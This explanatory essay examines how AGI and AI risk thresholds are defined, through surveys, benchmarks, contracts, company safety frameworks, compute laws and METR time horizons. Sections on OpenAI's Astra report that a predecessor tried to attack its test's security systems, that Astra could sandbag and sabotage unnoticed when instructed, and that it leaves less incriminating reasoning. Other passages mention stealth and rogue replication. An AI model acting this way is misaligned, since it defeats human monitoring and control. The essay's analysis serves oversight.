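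No respondent answered both questions, so none had to notice the conflict. The lead-ins also differed. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. They had a hard case in mind, whereas someone who reads only "every task" may picture typical tasks. The question on high-level machine intelligence also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain a large gap only if many respondents expected wars or bans to delay AI by decades. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment could, for instance by putting the list of occupations before both questions.

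The latest round, published in September 2026, used answers from December 2024. The 50% dates moved to 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says the survey team remain unsure why the gap is so large. Only about 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and the sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues it was drawn from. The answers also predate GPT-5 and later models.

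Other changes in wording have had surprisingly little effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey with an easier target, which required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Its combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 survey gave almost the same date, 2061, for "every task", but a date more than 70 years later for full automation, where the question said "occupation" instead of "task". Respondents may have reacted to the picture each phrase brought to mind without working out what it required.

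This makes the surveys a poor guide to when anything will happen. They are better evidence of changes in opinion, because the wording has stayed much the same. Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years closer. To summarise the forecasts, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions and recommends giving a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

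### Questions that someone has to settle

Metaculus is a website that scores volunteers on the accuracy of their forecasts. Someone eventually has to decide whether a forecasted event has happened, so the site's questions about general AI list specific tests.

To count as "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass a typed Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition. It must score at least 90% on a difficult set of sentences that require working out what a pronoun refers to, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play. The system has to be unified enough to explain its exam answers or report on its progress in the game, so a developer cannot simply bundle four separate programs.

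The "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes text, images and audio. It must also be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when equipped with suitable robotic parts. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems in a test set on the first attempt. In late July 2026, the median Metaculus forecasts were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

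Lists like these are easier to check than "every task", but the date depends on whichever condition is met last. If a system had an 80% chance of meeting each of four independent conditions by some year, its chance of meeting all four would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. The 2032 date is partly a forecast about robots, because the question would stay open until a machine assembled the car, even if a company had already built software that outperformed every office worker.

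The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out most physical work but sets a much higher standard for the rest. A system must do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. The median expert gave 2050 for AGI, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 2047.

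Both years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. A conditional median of 2050 therefore implies only about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) that AGI will exist by 2050, though this is approximate because medians from a group do not multiply exactly. The chance would pass 50% some time after 2050.

| Target | What it requires | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
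| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes a typed Turing test, a language test, a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, builds a model car and does well on exams and programming problems | October 2032 |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 in the 2023 survey, 2042 in the next |
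| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it arrives before 2100 |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 in the 2023 survey, 2098 in the next |

The definitions do not explain all the differences in the table. Metaculus attracts volunteers interested in the subject, while the institute recruited its panel, and these two groups might give different dates even for the same event. The comparison between tasks and occupations is more informative about the effect of definitions because the people asked about each came from the same pool of researchers.

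Experts can also disagree about the future when the target is clearly defined. Mathematicians can recognise a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving one of these problems by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. More careful wording would not remove that disagreement.

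### One model, two scores

Even a numerical test can leave its central condition unstated. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, which produces the test, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The score compares the number of actions a system uses with a human baseline.

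On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results that day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both were for the same model, run with a different harness (the software around the model) each time.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry notes from one move to the next, but it has to select what to include, and it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves private reasoning between moves and compresses the conversation history when it gets too long.

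OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much these features matter. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with both features on. Without the features, the model had to work out the game again at every move. The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model eventually could no longer see its earlier actions.

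For Astra, memory mattered more than extra thinking. It scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

Each harness is fair for a different purpose. The Provider Adapter puts the model in a position more like that of a human player, who remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The higher score matters more for a threshold of concern because OpenAI offers the same features to its customers. Results with tools likewise mattered more in the puzzle tests.

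People also mixed the two results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the benchmark, and its table lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol ran with the Standard one. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also reports that, with a harness built by Nvidia, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level.

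OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*).

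ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world. Its refusal was reasonable and did not depend on which harness was right.

The games are even weaker evidence that the model meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI. The company's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so testing for it requires comparing a model with workers in many occupations. OpenAI's GDPval test is closer to this, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the company left it out of the launch materials. OpenAI did publish a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether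 a model can automate workflows with several steps, but that score alone does not show whether the model outperforms the people who do such work.

If a forecasting question had asked when a model would first score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3, without naming a harness, both sides could have claimed to be right that day.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on a definition of AGI. Microsoft received the rights in exchange for investing in OpenAI, but the agreement said they would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from its beginnings in 2019.

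At first, the only public definition was the one in OpenAI's charter. It doesn't specify who should measure "most economically valuable work", or how. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies set a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

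Profit is a poor proxy for generality, although this test looks much easier to apply than the charter because accountants can count profits. A company could earn $100 billion from one very popular product. A system that could do any job might earn little if competitors sold something similar at cost. The test also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would still have had to judge that ability before the money arrived.

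OpenAI had a conflict of interest in deciding whether it had achieved AGI, because declaring AGI would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft, its largest partner. According to TechRadar, OpenAI could trigger the original clause on its own. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration (Microsoft, 2025). They also limited the effects of a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

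The companies removed the trigger six months later. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, its licence runs until 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied. In September, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

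OpenAI and Microsoft had strong reasons to find a workable definition of AGI, and good lawyers to write it. They ended up with fixed dates and a cap on payments, which both sides can check without agreeing on what intelligence is. When Brockman later welcomed reporters to the AGI era, his statement did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

### A step or a slope

A single threshold for AGI makes most sense if general intelligence is all or nothing. People who think it is point out that someone who has never seen noughts and crosses can read the rules, think for an hour and work out that the centre square is valuable, without playing a round. They argue that this requires a general method of planning that can use any new concept as soon as the mind forms it. A system without this method can learn a new concept but has to find out by trial and error what to do with it. On this view, a system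 either has the method or lacks it, much as a machine either can or can't run every possible program.

Their opponents think general intelligence comes by degrees. Computers that can run any program have existed for decades, and combining them with planning methods produced no sudden leap. Other animals also form new concepts and learn flexibly. On this view, people differ from other animals mostly because language lets them pass on ideas and techniques, which can accumulate gradually. This explanation is simpler because it accounts for the gap without an extra ingredient. The other side replies that language would be useless to a mind that lacked the general method.

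Data on AI's performance at work favour the gradual view. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks, and reports little sign of sudden jumps within narrow groups of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. However, the study covered only tasks that language models could plausibly do, and someone who holds the sharp view could argue that average scores on familiar work are a poor way to detect a new ability to handle unfamiliar tasks.

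Astra does not appear to be the missing jump, because a sudden jump in general ability should have raised more than a few scores. ARC Prize described Astra as a "step-function change", and it scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness. But both models scored 61 on a broad index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, TNW reports.

A sharp rise on one test can also come from steady progress if the test requires long runs of correct moves. In the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, for example, gradually cutting a player's error rate from one move in 100 to one in 1,000 raises the chance of a perfect solution from about 8% to 77%.

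If general intelligence is a step, a single threshold could mark a real boundary but would be hard to use as a warning. A system just below the step might have so many specialised skills that it looked general, and one just above it might be too clumsy to stand out. Tests could therefore detect the change only after it had happened, so people would need to act on some earlier sign.

If general intelligence comes in degrees, any single threshold for it is partly arbitrary. Systems just below the threshold would be almost as capable as those just above it, and some dangerous abilities would arrive long before the rest. OpenAI, for example, placed Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks and restricted access to its most powerful hacking abilities without needing to settle whether the model was AGI.

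## Two thresholds now in force

OpenAI defines its Critical level by what a model can do to other people's software. The European Union and California set their thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Neither kind of threshold requires anyone to decide whether a system thinks.

### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger.

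For cyber capability, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- With tools but no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

"Devise" is a mental word, but it passes McDermott's renaming test here. If OpenAI had written that the model "G0034s" an attack, testers could still check whether the attack was new and whether it worked.

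The definition still leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a target must be to count as "hardened". It sets scores in advance for its automated tests, but treats them only as indications. The final decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews that evidence and recommends safeguards, and the company's senior leadership can accept or reject its advice.

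To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, using the most capable settings and the best harness available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

### From "cannot rule out" to a designation

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. This is a weaker claim than saying that Astra had them, because a model could be well below the Critical level while testers still lacked the evidence to show it. But the weaker claim is a useful trigger for precautions because a company can act on it before it has finished testing.

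| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Preliminary evidence that Astra may be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | No new statement on the level | Restarted the large run |
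| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient for release | Announced limits on access to its advanced cyber abilities |
| 3 September | No change | Began releasing Astra |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several kinds of evidence the company gathered between the first statement and the designation. On ExploitBench, a public test that uses known software flaws, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI thinks this score may be inflated because Astra's training data probably included information about old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one.

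The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to try the public version. It succeeded 12 hours later. It also compromised the operating system within 12 hours.

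An outside security company, Irregular, tested Astra on a wider range of real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These results fit the definition imperfectly. The experts tested Astra on well-protected targets, but only two pieces of software, while the definition calls for "many". Astra failed against the best-protected of the many targets in Irregular's tests. The two groups may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI may also have got more out of the model, since it let Astra run up to 64 subagents (helper agents) for many hours. A strict reading could have kept Astra at High. OpenAI chose the more cautious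 reading, which makes sense if missing a dangerous capability is worse than wrongly reporting one.

### What OpenAI restricted

OpenAI wanted to prevent people from using Astra for attacks and to prevent Astra from attacking anything without permission. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also trained the public version to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitors that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these monitors may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

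OpenAI encrypted stored copies of Astra, isolated the computers it ran on, and monitored every internal use of the model that involved tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a serious alert goes to staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring an activity increases the computing power needed by about 20%.

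The Critical level is about capability, but the case for releasing Astra also rests on how the model tends to behave. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces very hard or impossible hacking tasks and can try to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

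Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Because it was following instructions, these results show a capability rather than a propensity. But this capability weakens one of the main safeguards OpenAI relied on and makes low scores on future capability tests less reassuring.

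The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, the company paused some of its work and continued the rest under tighter controls. That is compatible with the rule if the new controls were themselves the Critical standard, but outsiders had no earlier one to compare them with. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. In late October 2026, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version.

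GPT-6.1 Terra, released with the protections built for Astra, costs a tenth as much per token as Astra. OpenAI's example of a task for it is copying invoice details into accounting software. A Critical rating therefore does not prevent a model from being released to the public. A far more capable successor could not be rated higher than Terra for cyber capability, because Critical is the framework's highest level.

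### Reasoning levels and research speed

Google DeepMind does use a mental word in one of its thresholds. Version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes watching for a baseline level of "instrumental reasoning", which means working out what steps would serve a goal. It ties that level to an effect, which is that the model could undermine human control if nobody added further safeguards.

Tying the term to an effect makes it much more useful than "reasoning" alone. A model that reasons very well about chess but has no information about how people supervise it would not qualify. To apply the level, testers need to check for narrower abilities, such as the ability to work out its own situation and the ability to act without its overseers noticing. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a level named "Stealth and Situational Awareness" after these two abilities.

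Google DeepMind called its instrumental reasoning levels exploratory and set no explicit rules for acceptable risk. This made them closer to a research plan than to OpenAI's Critical level, which includes an instruction to stop. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the update, the new "tracked" levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a risk becomes critical.

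Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and defines it without mental words. The threshold is met when the pace of development has doubled and stayed there, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate takes only one. Readers of version 3 pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. These can differ greatly, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1.

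An earlier version of the policy gave a number for a similar test. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which combines the computing power used in training with efficiency improvements, had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth in a single year would therefore be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a larger change. One way to reach it is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. If AI tripled the pace of development, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not this part of OpenAI's. Both tests also detect the change late, since nobody can confirm a sustained rise in speed until it has lasted for some time. OpenAI therefore added an earlier sign, an AI agent that is better than human research scientists.

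### Counting operations

Laws in the EU and California set thresholds based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

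A simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute for a standard language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter for each token.

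Take two models trained on 15 trillion tokens. With 70 billion parameters, the estimate is

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

which is below the EU's line. With 400 billion parameters, it is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

which is above it, though still well below California's. The table adds two more cases.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the EU figure? | Above the California figure? |
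|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 70 billion | 25 trillion | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the conversation tests, is very close to the third case. Meta says training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N should include only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion at a time would need about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations for 15 trillion tokens, fewer than the 70-billion-parameter model. The formula covers only the main training run, but both laws also count later training.

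### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training it, because it has to reserve the chips, but it can't test the model's capabilities until the model exists. Suppose it has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, so they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, and training the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 104 days. The EU can therefore require developers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training hasn't finished.

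Compute is also hard to dispute. An auditor can compare the formula's estimate with the number of chips and the time they ran. The number of operations doesn't depend on the quality of the prompts, the choice of harness, or whether a target counts as "hardened". It also stays the same if a model hides its abilities from testers, as Astra did when instructed to.

But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship changes over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using an eighth of the compute, about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations. The new model would fall well below the EU's threshold despite being as capable as one above it.

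Newer models can also take less compute to train than the ones they replace. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, by devoting relatively more of it to later training that improves reasoning. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would probably have placed GPT-4.5, the weaker model, above GPT-5.

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when people use it. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a million-token chain of thought takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. This is tiny compared with training, but it can determine whether the model solves a problem. Training compute doesn't capture the effect of the harness either, since Astra's was the same for both of its ARC-AGI-3 scores.

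The EU's law allows for some of these problems. Exceeding its compute threshold creates a presumption, which a developer can challenge with evidence that its model does not pose systemic risks. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users, and can change the threshold as technology improves. These provisions make compute easier to defend as a way of choosing which models to examine first, but it still doesn't measure danger, and the Commission needs some other reason to examine an efficient model below the threshold.

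### Companies as their own judges

A threshold on capability avoids many of these problems because it measures something much closer to the harm. The main objection to company thresholds is that the company both sets and applies them. OpenAI defined Critical, decided that Astra met the definition, and judged its own safeguards good enough for release. Irregular tested what the model could do, but OpenAI did not need its approval to launch.

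A company can also change its rules. The 2023 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* let the company release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower for risk after safeguards, and keep developing one only if it scored "high" or lower. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, finds the newer structure more sensible but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that the safeguards work.

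Anthropic's February 2026 policy change is a clearer example. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model beyond one of its capability thresholds only after the required safeguards were in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the new version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

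What other companies have built now affects whether Anthropic stops, so two models with identical capabilities could lead to different decisions. A rival close behind does not make a model less dangerous, although it might reduce the benefit of pausing alone.

The companies' main defence is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the world may end up with the same capabilities and worse safeguards. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. To do so, it must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

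Anthropic's other answer is to let more people see its decisions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promises to publish reports on the risks of its models, with some redactions, and aims to have credible outside parties review them. Publishing these reports makes bad decisions easier to notice, but doesn't oblige the company to reverse them.

Companies can also point out that they have slowed down even when it hurt them. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper also describes a safety review that models must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to public release. These measures go beyond written promises, but the Hugging Face break-in prompted some of the pauses, so not all of them are evidence that the threshold worked. Anthropic also delayed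 the main training of new models by six weeks in 2026, after it had weakened its pledge, which shows that a company can stop without having promised to, although nobody else can count on it doing so.

California's law uses a compute threshold to make developers' own risk thresholds more binding. A developer with annual revenue over $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developer still chooses those thresholds and can lower its standards, but it must publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The state can fine a developer that does not follow its own framework.

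### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

By December 2026, OpenAI was calling for thresholds that all leading developers would share. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first threshold, it would have to show that people could monitor the model well enough. Under shared rules, a company that took precautions would not fall behind careless rivals for doing so. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

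The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It comes from the same score, −ln(p), that the Centaur study used for predictions of people's choices:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln(p))

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation to a model's "IQ", and would combine it with other tests.

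Perplexity would fix one weakness of compute thresholds, because it would still fall when a developer found a more efficient way to train a model. It would not account for computation at the time of use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed, but the values come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.

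## How to build a threshold that means something

A usable threshold of concern has six parts. Suppose that a company wants AI agents to maintain its computers overnight with nobody watching. Its threshold might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The harm in view | An agent breaks into another company's systems |
| The capability that would enable it | Finding and exploiting security flaws over many steps without help |
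| The test | Hard maintenance jobs in a copy of the network, with forbidden systems within reach. Any attempt to enter one counts as a failure |
| The margin for error | The company acts unless it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2% |
| The response | A person supervises every job |
| Who checks | An outside tester who is free to publish the result |

Every row requires a choice that someone could get wrong.

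### From harm to capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends starting with a limit on the harm itself, as other industries already do. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

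A risk model then connects the limit to a capability. Suppose that a developer accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 that someone will use its model to shut down a power grid. It estimates a 10% chance that a group will try in a given year, and a 1% chance that its safeguards will fail to stop them. If s is the chance that an attack with the model's help would then succeed, the limit is

0.1 × 0.01 × s = 0.0001, so s = 0.1

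The developer should act before the model can give such a group a one-in-ten chance of success. If the safeguards would fail 5% of the time, the limit drops to one in fifty. A capability threshold therefore depends on the safeguards around the model.

All these inputs are guesses, and Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds because they are easier to test. They would use training compute, the basis of the EU and California thresholds, only as an early filter. Still, a written risk model lets an outsider see which guess matters most and challenge it.

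### What the test measures

Many AI tests do not clearly define what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined the property they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all 445 had a widely agreed definition.

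A benchmark can define a skill well and still test it with poor questions. Some benchmarks borrow questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because students take it without calculators. A model's score on these questions would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters for a threshold because a score just above it may differ from one just below it only by luck.

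The review ends in 2024 and covers published benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about companies' private tests for dangerous capabilities. The experts also agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same paper. But their advice applies to any threshold. They suggest, for example, that whoever designs a test for a disputed property should say what does not count, such as repeating memorised answers in a test of reasoning. For the overnight agents, the company would have to say whether scanning a forbidden system without entering it counts as a failure.

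### METR's time horizon

Autonomy is hard to define, and METR measures it by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers, including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model usually finishes faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

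1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. Testers choose a harness for the model using a small, separate set of tasks.
3. The model attempts each task in the main set six times.
4. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
5. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

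The curve has the same form as the capability model described earlier, with difficulty measured by the logarithm of the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of 12 hours and β = 0.7, a model would complete about 80% of three-hour tasks, but it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about eight minutes or less.

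Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success standard does not address reliability, which he sees as the main problem with these systems. METR does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The right standard depends on the harm. A company that lets an agent run its payroll needs near-perfect reliability, while a criminal who can attack a thousand targets may need only a 5% success rate.

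METR has used the measure to judge specific dangers. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Based on this and other evidence, METR judged the model a low-risk step towards either automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself and operates outside human control.

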